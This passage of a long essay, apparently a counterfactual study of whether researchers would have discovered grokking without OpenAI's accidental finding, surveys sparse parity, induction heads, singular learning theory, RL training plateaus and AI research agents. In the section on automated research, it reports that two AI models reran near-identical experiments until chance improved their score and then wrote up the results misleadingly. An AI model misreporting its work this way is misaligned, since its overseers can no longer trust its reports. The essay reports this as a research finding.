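The streaming experiments would also have made researchers less likely to give up on a flat accuracy curve, because they would have watched thousands of such curves suddenly rise. This could have counteracted the habit of early stopping, which is probably the main obstacle to finding grokking by any route. But a flat curve on streaming data shows that the network hasn't learned the task yet, whereas an overfitted network has near-zero training loss, so its training appears to be finished.

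### What the same researchers did in 2021

An earlier paper by four of the six researchers, *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021), gives some evidence of what they did before they cited grokking. It came out in October 2021, between the grokking workshop and the full grokking paper, and its discussion of related work doesn't mention grokking. Its authors might have heard of the workshop presentation, but nothing in their experiments suggests that it influenced them.

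They wanted to know how many examples a transformer needs to find a few relevant bits in a long string. In their main experiment, the label was 1 only if three secret bits were all 1 (the AND rule). They trained small transformers on fixed samples of 50 to 200 strings, with weight decay, and tested them on 10,000 held-out strings every ten steps. They ran 50 trials for each combination of 11 string lengths and 16 sample sizes, or 8,800 runs in total. Every run reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 steps, but many runs with small samples still did poorly on held-out strings.

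The team stopped every run at 1,000 steps. It counted a run as a success if held-out accuracy ever passed 99% and as a failure otherwise, and it labeled one example failure "overfitting". This is the problem described earlier for studies of data requirements. For comparison, the fastest of Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers needed 6,500 steps to generalize on modular addition.

Longer runs might not have helped. Edelman and colleagues used weight decay ten thousand times weaker than Power and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and nobody seems to have published what happens to these networks after step 1,000. A late rise in accuracy would also have been less striking on AND. Three random bits are all 1 only an eighth of the time, so a network that always answers 0 is already right on 87.5% of strings, and a jump from there to 100% is easier to overlook than one from 50%.

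In the same paper, the team tried sparse parity with three secret bits. They trained these networks for 10,000 steps because parity takes longer to learn. They also switched to streaming data, with 2,048 new strings at each step, and reported "abrupt phase transitions from random guessing to perfect classification".

By October 2021, these researchers had observed memorization with held-out testing in one experiment and a sudden jump from chance in another. Training on parity with a fixed sample for long enough would have combined the two. They published that combination nine months later, after the full grokking paper had come out. They might have published it at about the same time without that paper, since they were already working on the problem and found the parity result puzzling. But they hadn't found grokking in 8,800 runs with repeated data and regular testing, because all of the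 runs used the same stopping rule.

One paper did 44 times as many runs as the invented figure of 200 relevant runs a year used earlier, so the number of runs was probably much less of a limit than their settings. The paper is also a good example of runs from one laboratory failing together.

### A sudden change in language models

Barak and colleagues were interested in sudden jumps but did not seem worried about them, and they wrote in their paper that they saw no direct societal impacts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is a much better example of threat-directed research. The team, mostly at Anthropic, wanted to make language models safer by working out what happens inside them. One of its stated reasons for studying phase changes was that dangerous behavior might also emerge abruptly.

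The team followed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training. It measured how much better each model predicted text later in a passage by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In all the ordinary models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. For the large models, that was perhaps the first 1 or 2% of training.

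At the same time, the models developed *induction heads*, components that complete repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, an induction head that reads "Mrs" again finds what followed it last time and predicts "Dursley". Models got better at predicting words that repeated earlier text and worse when the text broke the pattern, as when "Mrs Potter" appeared for the first time. The team also changed the design of some models so that induction heads could form in a single layer, and the sudden improvement then appeared in one-layer models too. Removing the heads from small models took away most of the ability.

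"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came out in March 2022 and cites grokking as the closest known parallel to its phase change. It would probably have reported much the same results without grokking, since the team had described induction heads in an earlier paper and the change was visible as a bump in the ordinary training loss. But the experiments were far from the conditions for grokking, because the "models never saw the same training data twice" and so could not memorize their examples first and generalize later.

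"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" might next have led to a search for a smaller version of the phase change it described, and some people began one very quickly. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, wrote in a comment on the paper that he had already taught induction to a model on an artificial dataset. Later that year he and Neel Nanda, one of the paper's main authors, published an analysis of grokking. So people who cared about phase changes in large models were willing to study arithmetic in tiny ones, at least once somebody had shown that it was interesting.

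Without that example, they could have kept studying induction, which Howe later forecast in small transformers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer must use labeled examples in its input to label a new one. During training, its accuracy stays near 50% and then jumps to 99.99%, and it also does well on examples and labels it has never seen. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that on an even simpler version of the task, the training time before the ability emerges grows with the square of the input length.

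### Later programs

Since then, the study of phase transitions has become a research program called *developmental interpretability*, which tries to explain how abilities and internal structures form during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces it to work from 2023. Much of it uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, which describes learning as a competition between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple. In its basic form, a solution is favored if it has a low value of

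*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss, and λ is the *learning coefficient*, a measure of the solution's complexity (unrelated to weight decay, which also goes by λ). Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has no loss and a λ of 50. The crude solution wins up to about 22,500 examples, and then the balance tips to the complex one. The theory therefore predicts sudden transitions between different kinds of solution as the amount of data grows.

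Researchers apply this to a real network by treating training as an idealized version of the same process and checking whether the predictions hold. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses estimates of the learning coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts that a training example's influence on the network changes over time and peaks at the transitions.

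These methods suit grokking well because the learning coefficient can distinguish two networks with the same training loss, such as one that has memorized a table and one that has learned the rule. It is less clear whether the theory would have led anyone to discover grokking. On a fixed training set, both solutions have almost no loss, so the formula favors whichever is less complex. It doesn't predict how long a network will take to switch, because the simplification that makes the problem solvable leaves out the delay, as it did in the physicists' calculations in the 1990s.

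The "quantization model", a simplified model of emergence that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats a language model's knowledge as many separate pieces, each learned more or less at once. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, so the overall loss can fall smoothly even though each piece arrives in a jump. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud said he hoped such understanding would help prevent the worst failures of advanced AI. But he had already worked on two papers about grokking. His example of a sudden change during training, induction, came from Anthropic's work, and his own experiments with language models compared models of different sizes.

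*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) trains transformers on an artificial language to study what makes abilities appear suddenly. Its name comes from percolation in physics, where adding links to a network one at a time suddenly joins many small clusters into a large one. The paper's setup is close to what a threat-directed researcher might want, a small system for studying surprising abilities in large models. But it came more than two years after the full grokking paper and draws on studies of both grokking and induction heads.

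### How close they came

The table compares the experiments that came nearest in time.

| Experiment | Motive | Data | Held-out testing | Length | Knowledge of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, AND | What transformers learn easily | Repeated | Every 10 steps | 1,000 steps | Possible, but no sign of it |
| Edelman and colleagues, parity | Same | Streaming | No separate set | 10,000 steps | Same |
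| Olsson and colleagues, ordinary text | Safety | Streaming | Every text is new | 10,000 steps for small models | Cited |
| Barak and colleagues, parity | Emergent capabilities | Streaming | Fresh strings | Up to 100,000 steps | Cited |
| Barak and colleagues, small samples | Emergent capabilities | Repeated | Fresh strings | Long enough to show the delay | Cited |

The argument for an independent discovery is that existing experiments needed few changes. Edelman and colleagues' parity experiment needed a fixed sample, suitable weight decay and perhaps a longer run. Barak and colleagues' main experiments already ran for long enough. Both teams had experience testing networks on unseen strings, and accuracy on parity starts at 50%, so a late rise to 100% would have been hard to miss. Their interest in parity came from learning theory and was well established before the full grokking paper,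 so it would presumably have continued without that paper.

However, the only experiments in the table that show grokking were run by people who already knew what to look for. An experiment can stay one change away from a discovery for years, as Pollack's did, and the change looks small mainly because we now know which one to make. Streaming data is also the natural choice for studying a sudden jump without overfitting getting in the way, and language models are trained in much the same way, so nobody was bound to see it as an oversight and correct it.

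Research on phase transitions still seems a much more promising route than testing large models. It would have had perhaps an even chance of finding grokking by the end of 2023 and a three in four chance by the end of 2026, most likely in a sparse parity task. Those figures include people who were only curious about sudden jumps. Researchers who were worried about the jumps would have had a lower chance, perhaps one in five by the end of 2023 and two in five by the end of 2026. This is because the safety-motivated team was studying language models on data that didn't repeat, while the people closest to the right experiment were learning theorists.

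## Is grokking the same kind of event as a sudden jump in a large model?

Grokking matters to someone worried about sudden jumps in large models only if the two have something in common. If they don't, research on the jumps could succeed without finding grokking, and finding grokking would do little to explain the jumps.

People who call grokking and a sudden jump in a large model alike may mean that both curves stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, that the curves have the same cause, or that the same measurements would give warning of both. The first and third claims can be true without the second, because similar curves can have different causes, and one warning sign can have several causes, as a fever can.

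### Similar curves

A similar curve is weak evidence that two events are of the same kind, as a recent dispute about image classifiers shows. These networks often fail on images altered slightly to fool them. In 2024 Humayun and colleagues reported that networks trained far past overfitting suddenly began to resist such attacks, and called this a form of grokking. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog reproduced the curve in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), using a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits.

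Most of the jump in robustness came from a fault in the test. The team's attack follows the slope of the network's loss to find a damaging change to the image. After very long training, rounding errors like those Prieto and colleagues had described left the attack without a usable slope. The attack failed, so the network looked robust, but a stronger attack fooled it on many more images. When the team calculated with more digits, the late improvement disappeared. In a larger classifier, the extra digits only delayed the improvement, but an attack that corrected for the rounding problem succeeded almost every time.

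Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make its rewarded attempts at a problem more likely, produces some of the most striking training curves in large models. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on puzzles adapted from an old computer game. The model had to write a program, in a language the researchers had invented, for a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. In the main experiment, the factory had to accept any tape that contained a certain pattern. The researchers used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

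Rewarding only complete solutions gave the model nothing to learn from, so the team first gave partial credit for each test a program passed and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The training method helps explain the shape. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, and a puzzle provided a training signal only if some of its attempts did better than others. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the number of useful puzzles per step is roughly as follows:

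| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Puzzles per step with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |

Early successes are rare, but each one makes further successes more likely, so the success rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the plateau in their curve is in the score on the training puzzles. The model couldn't have memorized solutions during the plateau, because it had hardly found any. This is abrupt learning in Baherwani and colleagues' terms.

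Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain such plateaus mathematically, without any role for memorization, in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They study problems that chain together many simple operations, with a reward only for the right final answer. As a simplified example, suppose a model gets each operation right half the time. It completes a chain of 4 about once in 16 attempts, but a chain of 20 only about once in a million. If the training problems include many lengths in between, practice on each length makes the next one feasible, and progress is steady. If the lengths jump from 4 to 20, the model stays stuck on the long chains until practice on the short ones has made each operation much more reliable. At 90% per operation, it completes the chain of 20 about 12% of the time. They also trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, and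 found steady progress when the range of difficulty was smooth and long plateaus when it had large gaps.

A developer can therefore create or remove this kind of jump by choosing different problems. Changing the reward can also help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, attributes many plateaus to all-or-nothing rewards and recommends partial credit. But when Sun and colleagues used partial credit alone, fewer than 0.01% of attempts were complete solutions.

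If grokking and jumps in large models have only the shape of their curves in common, people worried about sudden jumps would have lost little by not knowing about grokking. It is a useful reminder that a model which fails a test today may pass it after more training, but these puzzles, sparse parity, and induction heads show the same thing.

### Competition as a shared cause

A shared cause would matter more. The main candidate is competition between memorizing answers and learning a rule, which explains grokking in the standard experiments. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to extend this explanation to all three phenomena.

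They trained one-layer transformers of many sizes on addition modulo 113. Larger networks could memorize more examples, but they also needed fewer examples to learn the rule instead of memorizing. With 2,600 training examples, the smallest networks couldn't memorize everything, so they reduced their loss by learning part of the rule. Mid-sized networks memorized everything, and their held-out accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy partly recovered in larger networks, because for them the rule was nearly as efficient as memorizing. This is double descent over model size instead of training time. With 4,000 examples or more, accuracy rose with size without a dip.

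The team then produced a jump like those in large language models. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers, which a network could only memorize. Held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that smaller networks had no room left for the addition rule. Language models may face a similar problem, since they must store many facts while learning general skills.

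This experiment shows that competition can cause a sudden jump as networks get larger, but not that it caused any of the known jumps in language models. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only algorithmic tasks. One result fits their explanation poorly. If small networks lack room, doubling the number of random answers should raise the size at which addition appears, but it made little difference.

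Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a long delay before a model generalized on a task closer to what language models do. A model that knows Barack's wife is Michelle, and when Michelle was born, should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The team trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities, plus a sample of the conclusions that follow from pairs of those facts. After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but at most 9.2% of the held-out conclusions. Training for around 50 times as long raised accuracy on the held-out conclusions to nearly 100%.

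The competition account fits this result well. There were 7.2 training conclusions for every basic fact used to derive them, so a network that memorizes everything must store 8.2 items per fact. A network that has learned to combine facts needs to store at most two, because it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and may need a copy of each fact in both places. When the team raised the ratio to 18 conclusions per fact, held-out accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training examples. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio didn't shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture of data matters more than the amount.

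Even after 2 million steps, the network couldn't combine the 5% of facts that the team had set aside. It had learned each of these facts individually, but its training data included no conclusions drawn from them. It apparently couldn't combine them because it had never stored them in its upper layers.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how much the late jump contributes. It reports that, on familiar kinds of data, a network that hasn't grokked already follows the same reasoning path as one that has, and that grokking and the reasoning mechanism can each occur without the other. The experiments use transformers that reuse the same layers, so they don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, but they weaken the idea that a late jump in accuracy marks when a network starts to reason.

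### Looking for the delay in language models

Wang and colleagues' network needed more than 1,000 passes over its training examples to generalize, whereas large language models train on most of their text about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in the latter kind of training, using ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

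For each of four subjects (math, code, common sense and chemistry), Li and colleagues took 10,000 texts from the training data and 10,000 benchmark questions. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of texts with groups of similar questions. In the math groups they plotted, the loss leveled off first and accuracy on the matching questions jumped later, with longer delays for harder material. They call this "local grokking", because the groups went through it at different times and the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

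The jumps are less impressive because Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Accuracy within each group was therefore likely to rise steeply at about that time, even if the model's overall progress was smooth. "Memorized" also has an unusual meaning here. They note that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it, in which case a low loss already reflects some generalization.

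Muckatira and colleagues raise two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so the pattern may not come from the main phase of training alone, and Li and colleagues had no held-out set for comparison. Muckatira and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences such as "The students perform" to incorrect ones. The models took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) on sentences whose key phrases didn't occur in the training text than on sentences whose key phrases did. This held for five of the six grammatical patterns that met the team's criteria. A smooth measure of the models' preferences generally improved over the same period, so the scoring doesn't explain the result.

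The delay is real but may not come from memorization. The team counted a phrase as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so at step 500 some "seen" phrases hadn't occurred yet. Phrases that occur in ordinary text also tend to contain common words in common combinations, which a model may learn sooner. The delay is also much shorter than in the best-known grokking experiments, and 80% is well below the near-perfect training accuracy Zhao requires to call a delay grokking.

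Large models may come closer to the conditions for grokking in future. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers are running out of good human-written text, which makes longer training on the same data more attractive. Later stages of training already repeat small datasets. Sun and colleagues' model went over its 742 puzzles about 29 times during the plateau. That is far fewer passes than Wang and colleagues' network needed, but that much repetition makes memorization possible once a model can get its training examples right.

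### The jump without the delay

Grokking combines a jump with a delay, and the two may have different causes. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, tested this idea on four small tasks. With plenty of data, the loss dropped suddenly on training and held-out examples alike. With limited data and weight decay, the same tasks showed grokking. For five-digit addition, the limited training set had 700 examples out of 10 billion possible sums. Another task, continuing a repeated sequence, requires induction heads. These also appear suddenly in real language models, so the task links grokking directly to a known change in large models.

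Nanda and Lieberum suggest that the jump happens when a mechanism has several parts that are useful only together. An induction head, for example, relies on another component that records which word came before. Training strengthens both slowly at first, then faster as each makes the other more useful. Memorizing needs no such coordination, so with limited data the model memorizes first, which delays the jump. They call this explanation speculative.

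If they are right, the jump has the same cause in grokking and in some sudden changes in language models, but only grokking has the delay caused by memorization. This is the best argument that the two are related, because the same task can produce a jump with or without the delay. The five-digit addition task also fits Michaud's quantization model, since the loss on each digit of the answer dropped suddenly at its own time, while the total loss fell less abruptly.

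Nanda later warned against reading too much into grokking. In a review of the same work, he called it "a fragile and transitionary state", since slightly more data makes a network generalize immediately and slightly less leaves it only memorizing. He still took it as a hint that individual mechanisms form suddenly, but wanted much more evidence from real models. He also expected something like "true reasoning" to involve many mechanisms, each with its own jump, and so not to arrive all at once.

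Mikhail Belkin, who studies neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything that today's networks do. Later work has extended the search to invented facts and English grammar, but these are still a small part of what language models learn. Other sudden changes may need different explanations. The review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes several candidates, and notes that a model's ability to learn from its prompt can appear and then fade as training continues.

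Havlík, a philosopher, nevertheless classifies grokking with the sudden jumps in large models, because in both cases many small changes in a complex system produce a new ability. This classification may be reasonable, but it doesn't identify a cause that an experiment could test.

The value of discovering grokking depends on which of its causes it shares with sudden jumps in large models. If they share only the cause of the jump, small networks can show how mechanisms form, but researchers could learn much of that by training on streaming data, without knowing about grokking. If they also share the cause of the delay, developers might be able to hold back a dangerous ability, or bring a useful one forward, by changing weight decay or the mixture of data. There is little evidence for this in large models so far.

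### Would the same signs give warning?

People who want to prepare for a dangerous ability would gain most from a warning sign shared by grokking and sudden jumps in large models, even if the causes differ. Nanda told Quanta that things that seem sudden can "actually be gradual under the surface", which is true of both modular addition and sparse parity. But a useful sign has to be measurable before the jump, and it has to appear more often when a jump follows than when none does.

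Li and colleagues propose one for language models like OLMoE, which send each piece of text through a selection of smaller networks called experts. As the model improved, similar texts took increasingly similar routes. The two measures of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at more than 0.92 in absolute value, while training loss correlated with it much less consistently. However, the team calculated the correlations only from snapshots taken after accuracy had begun a sustained rise. With at most ten snapshots, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly. The measures may be a way to track an improvement already under way with little computation, but this analysis doesn't show that they can predict one.

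In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, partial credit rose and leveled off, and the jump came after the change of reward. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also rose and leveled off, but the model never produced a complete solution. An evaluator who treated rising partial credit as a warning would have been right in the main experiment but raised a false alarm on the harder puzzles. A few complete solutions would have been a better sign, but at a rate of 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 10,000 attempts to expect one.

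Measurements inside a network can also mislead. Humayun and colleagues supported their claim about robustness with a measure of how finely a network divides up the space around its training images. But this measure reflected a fault in training. Van den Beemt and colleagues found that it fell when training became unstable, and that it stayed stable or rose smoothly once they fixed the numerical problems.

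Howe's forecasts are the most direct evidence that warning methods can work for both kinds of event, since they covered grokking and the emergence of induction in small transformers. But the typical warning for induction was only about a tenth as long as for grokking, and nobody seems to have shown that a method developed on grokking can predict a dangerous ability in a large model. If one could, the discovery of grokking would be very useful to evaluators, who could test warning methods on hundreds of cheap training runs before relying on them in an expensive one.

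Some of the discovery's value doesn't depend on whether grokking resembles sudden jumps in large models. Nanda thinks the main effect of his work on grokking was to prove that researchers can work out the procedure a trained network has learned. Modular addition was unusually suitable for this because the network was small and the task had an exact rule, and grokking gave people a reason to care about the answer. He also warns that the specific techniques are "not very useful on real models".

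## How long might a delay have been, and what would it have cost?

The value of finding grokking early is roughly the length of the delay avoided multiplied by the yearly value of the work that couldn't have gone ahead without it. The earlier estimates for OpenAI's own team and for research on phase transitions suggest that the delay would probably have been one or two years, with some chance of a much longer one.

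A delay would also have postponed most of the later work without preventing it. If grokking had been discovered at the end of 2023, researchers would presumably have written many of the same papers two years later. People would have lost whatever use they made of the results in the meantime.

### What researchers did with the discovery

Theories of grokking began to appear in May 2022, four months after the full paper. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simplified network that represents each of two numbers as a point, adds the points, and passes the result to a second part that gives the answer. Suppose training has placed the points so that 5 and 9 add up to the same position as 6 and 8. A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if it never trained on that sum.

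Each pair of training sums with the same total pushes the points toward such an arrangement. With enough pairs, the only kind of arrangement that satisfies them all has the numbers evenly spaced along a line, and the network gets every sum right. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted a minimum training set of about 40% of the 55 possible sums, or 22, and the team's results from trained networks matched this prediction.

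Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay, and found grokking in a region between settings where networks generalize quickly and settings where they only memorize. They concluded that better settings could remove the delay. But the orderly arrangement of points also forms in networks that generalize quickly. Researchers could therefore have worked out this part of the theory without seeing grokking, though they would have lacked a reason to study such small addition problems.

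In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum published their work reverse-engineering a network. In a later review, Nanda valued it mainly as proof that such reverse-engineering is possible, and said he had "semi-accidentally" picked a very good problem.

The follow-up paper had more than 100 citations within a year. Nanda discounts many of these because authors often cite the paper just to show that the field exists. He would rather count the papers that wouldn't exist without it. He lists four that build on it substantially, including Varma and colleagues' account of why the rule replaces memorized answers. That account depended on the discovery of grokking, but explaining grokking is valuable only to the extent that it helps people understand other things.

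Nanda also thinks his results on the addition procedure and the explanation of grokking attract too much interest, and that readers underestimate how much harder it is to understand even a one-layer language model. He considers further work of this kind on small algorithmic tasks "largely played out". If he is right, starting some of that work later would have done little harm.

A commenter called orthonormal did not share this modest assessment and described the original post as "some of the most significant alignment work I've seen in recent years", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nanda thanked him, said he wouldn't put it in that category, and asked why orthonormal did. Nanda's view deserves more weight because he knows the work best and rated it modestly despite having an incentive to rate it highly. But he may have underestimated the value of proving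 that something is possible, which can be greatest when few people believe it.

### Could another small task have served?

The proof itself didn't require delayed generalization. Nanda could have trained his networks on much more of the addition table, and they would have generalized quickly and probably learned a similar procedure. Sparse parity would have been another candidate, because Merrill and colleagues' network needed few hidden units for it. Gwern commented under Nanda and Lieberum's post with a link to another small reverse-engineered network.

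None of these alternatives addressed a well-known puzzle. An explanation of how a tiny network adds numbers would have interested specialists, whereas Nanda's Twitter announcement of an explanation for grokking got about 300,000 views. He reports that at least one researcher he mentored entered the field because of the work. Without grokking, the field would probably have had a similar proof of concept but a smaller audience for it, and perhaps fewer recruits. Nanda thinks it plausible that, at the margin, less alignment effort should go into reverse-engineering networks, though he still considers recruitment to the field valuable.

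No AI company seems to have changed its safety practice because of grokking. The testing schedules described earlier depend on how much computation a company has used, which makes sense for anyone worried about larger models, whether or not they know about grokking. Howe's forecasting methods might eventually affect how companies test their models. So far, though, a two-year delay would have meant somewhat less understanding of small networks and less interest in reverse-engineering them, with no visible effect on the safety of deployed models.

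### How automation limits the delay

The delay probably also has an upper limit, because AI agents can now run small experiments by the hundred. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers gave it code that reproduces grokking and asked for new ideas to test. Using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system came up with 51 ideas and completed 25 papers for about $250 in total. A batch of that size took about 12 hours. The papers were mediocre, averaging 3.4 from an automated reviewer on a scale where papers accepted at a leading conference get about 6. But one tested a reasonable idea, adding reversed and negated sums to the training data, and reported that networks generalized much sooner.

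This shows how easy grokking experiments are to run once someone knows about the effect. The developers had already made most of the discovery by choosing the arithmetic tables and setting the program to record held-out loss and report how many steps a network took to reach perfect held-out accuracy.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy had an agent look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The earlier model of discovery assumed 200 relevant runs a year. At this rate, an agent would complete that many in about 14 hours.

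However, the agent had a single score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. If the 700 experiments ran one after another over two days, each had about four minutes. A small arithmetic network training at ten steps a second would complete about 2,500 steps in that time, while the fastest of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers needed 6,500 to generalize. The time limit would therefore work like early stopping. An agent trying to improve held-out accuracy would also favor settings that make networks generalize quickly, so it might remove the delay without ever observing it.

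Researchers can also run an experiment without recognizing a surprising result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, mostly by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their results misleadingly. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method did better but still didn't match it.

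This test is only partly relevant to grokking, because finding it requires no new method. Somebody has to let a run continue, look at the curve and take it seriously. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a later paper on the AI Scientist, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) doubt that such systems can yet make great conceptual leaps, but finding grokking didn't take one. But an agent that treats random variation as success might report a spurious effect as readily as a real one, and its human supervisors would have to tell them apart.

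Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, come closer to testing what discovering grokking required. They gave teams of six agents the main question and experimental setup from each of three recent papers, but not the findings. On average, the agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings, compared with about 14 to 21% for other systems. The agents did worst, at 41.9%, on the one task where they had to train the networks themselves. They concentrated on improving the networks' memory and rarely explained how some of the networks abruptly discard old information. Researchers would most likely have missed grokking in a similar way, by trying to improve the score and ignoring the odd behavior.

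The system also required each agent to commit to a research direction for a minimum period, and a supervising agent allowed changes only in exceptional cases. Agents were also prompted periodically to consider whether they were giving up too early. Without these two measures, the share of findings rediscovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Sticking with a research question is different from sticking with a single training run, but an agent discouraged from giving up might be more willing to let a hopeless-looking run continue.

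If nobody had found grokking by late 2026, someone could ask AI agents a broad question about how small networks learn arithmetic and have a reasonable chance of getting a clear example within days. The agents would be less likely to report it as a discovery, though that chance is rising quickly. Grokking would probably have been discovered by 2028 or soon after, so the delay would have been at most roughly six or seven years. This estimate assumes that people ask agents to explain what networks do, as well as to improve the networks' scores.

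### Testing rediscovery with an older model

An experiment could test whether an agent would discover grokking, but the test wouldn't be fair with today's models because they have read about it. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes grokking in an additional set of tasks where agents receive a published study's research question and try to rediscover its findings. On the main set, the best agent scored under 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its claims that were right with the share of the original findings it recovered. Most failures came from poor planning or wrong conclusions. The researchers found no strong sign that models were remembering the answers, but grokking is much better known than most of the findings they used.

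A smaller experiment shows how misleading a language model's memory can be. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports on a model that had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, in cases such as Einstein's break with the aether theory. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names. When the researchers disguised the names, it chose correctly 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

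A fair test needs a model trained only on text from before 2021, which shouldn't describe grokking because the OpenAI team first presented it in May 2021. Researchers have already built models of this kind. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of 12 language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text from that year or earlier. *SciTBERT* (2026) does something similar with scientific papers, patents and web pages, but its models process text and can't carry out research.

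The tester would teach a 2020 model to write code and run experiments, then give it a computer and a broad assignment. One group of runs might be assigned to "find out how sudden jumps in ability arise, so that people can prepare for dangerous ones", another to "find out how many examples a network needs to learn addition", and a third to work on the old puzzle of why large networks generalize. No assignment would mention delayed generalization or limit the number of training steps. Comparing how often each group finds grokking would test whether starting from a threat makes the discovery more or less likely.

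Many runs would be necessary, because even if none of 100 independent runs found grokking, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing the model a training log in which held-out accuracy rises very late would also help, to see whether it investigates the rise or treats it as a bug. This would separate failure to produce the effect from failure to recognize it.

Keeping later information out of the model is difficult. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model that was trained on text from before 1931 but had still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936. Such facts can get in through misdated texts or footnotes added later. A machine learning paper from 2019 could cause the same problem if its authors added a mention of grokking in a 2022 revision.

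Teaching the model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, because developers usually use examples written by newer models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, avoided much of this by building every response from the words of old documents. That works for conversation, but a 2020 model would also need training in how to do research. The developers designing that training would know about grokking, and even rewarding the model for patience with long training runs could reveal part of the answer.

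The more basic limit is that the DatedGPT models are probably too weak to manage a research project. They have 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. There is far more text from before 2021 than from before 1913, including plenty of code, so a much stronger 2020 model is possible. But training it would take far more than the 2,000 processor hours that each DatedGPT model took, and if it failed, the reason might still be only that it was too weak.

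Even a capable model would work differently from the researchers of 2021. It could run hundreds of experiments without getting bored or worrying about publication, and it wouldn't leave one running by accident, which is how grokking was discovered. Its success rate would therefore be better evidence of how easy grokking is to find deliberately than of how long people would have taken to find it.
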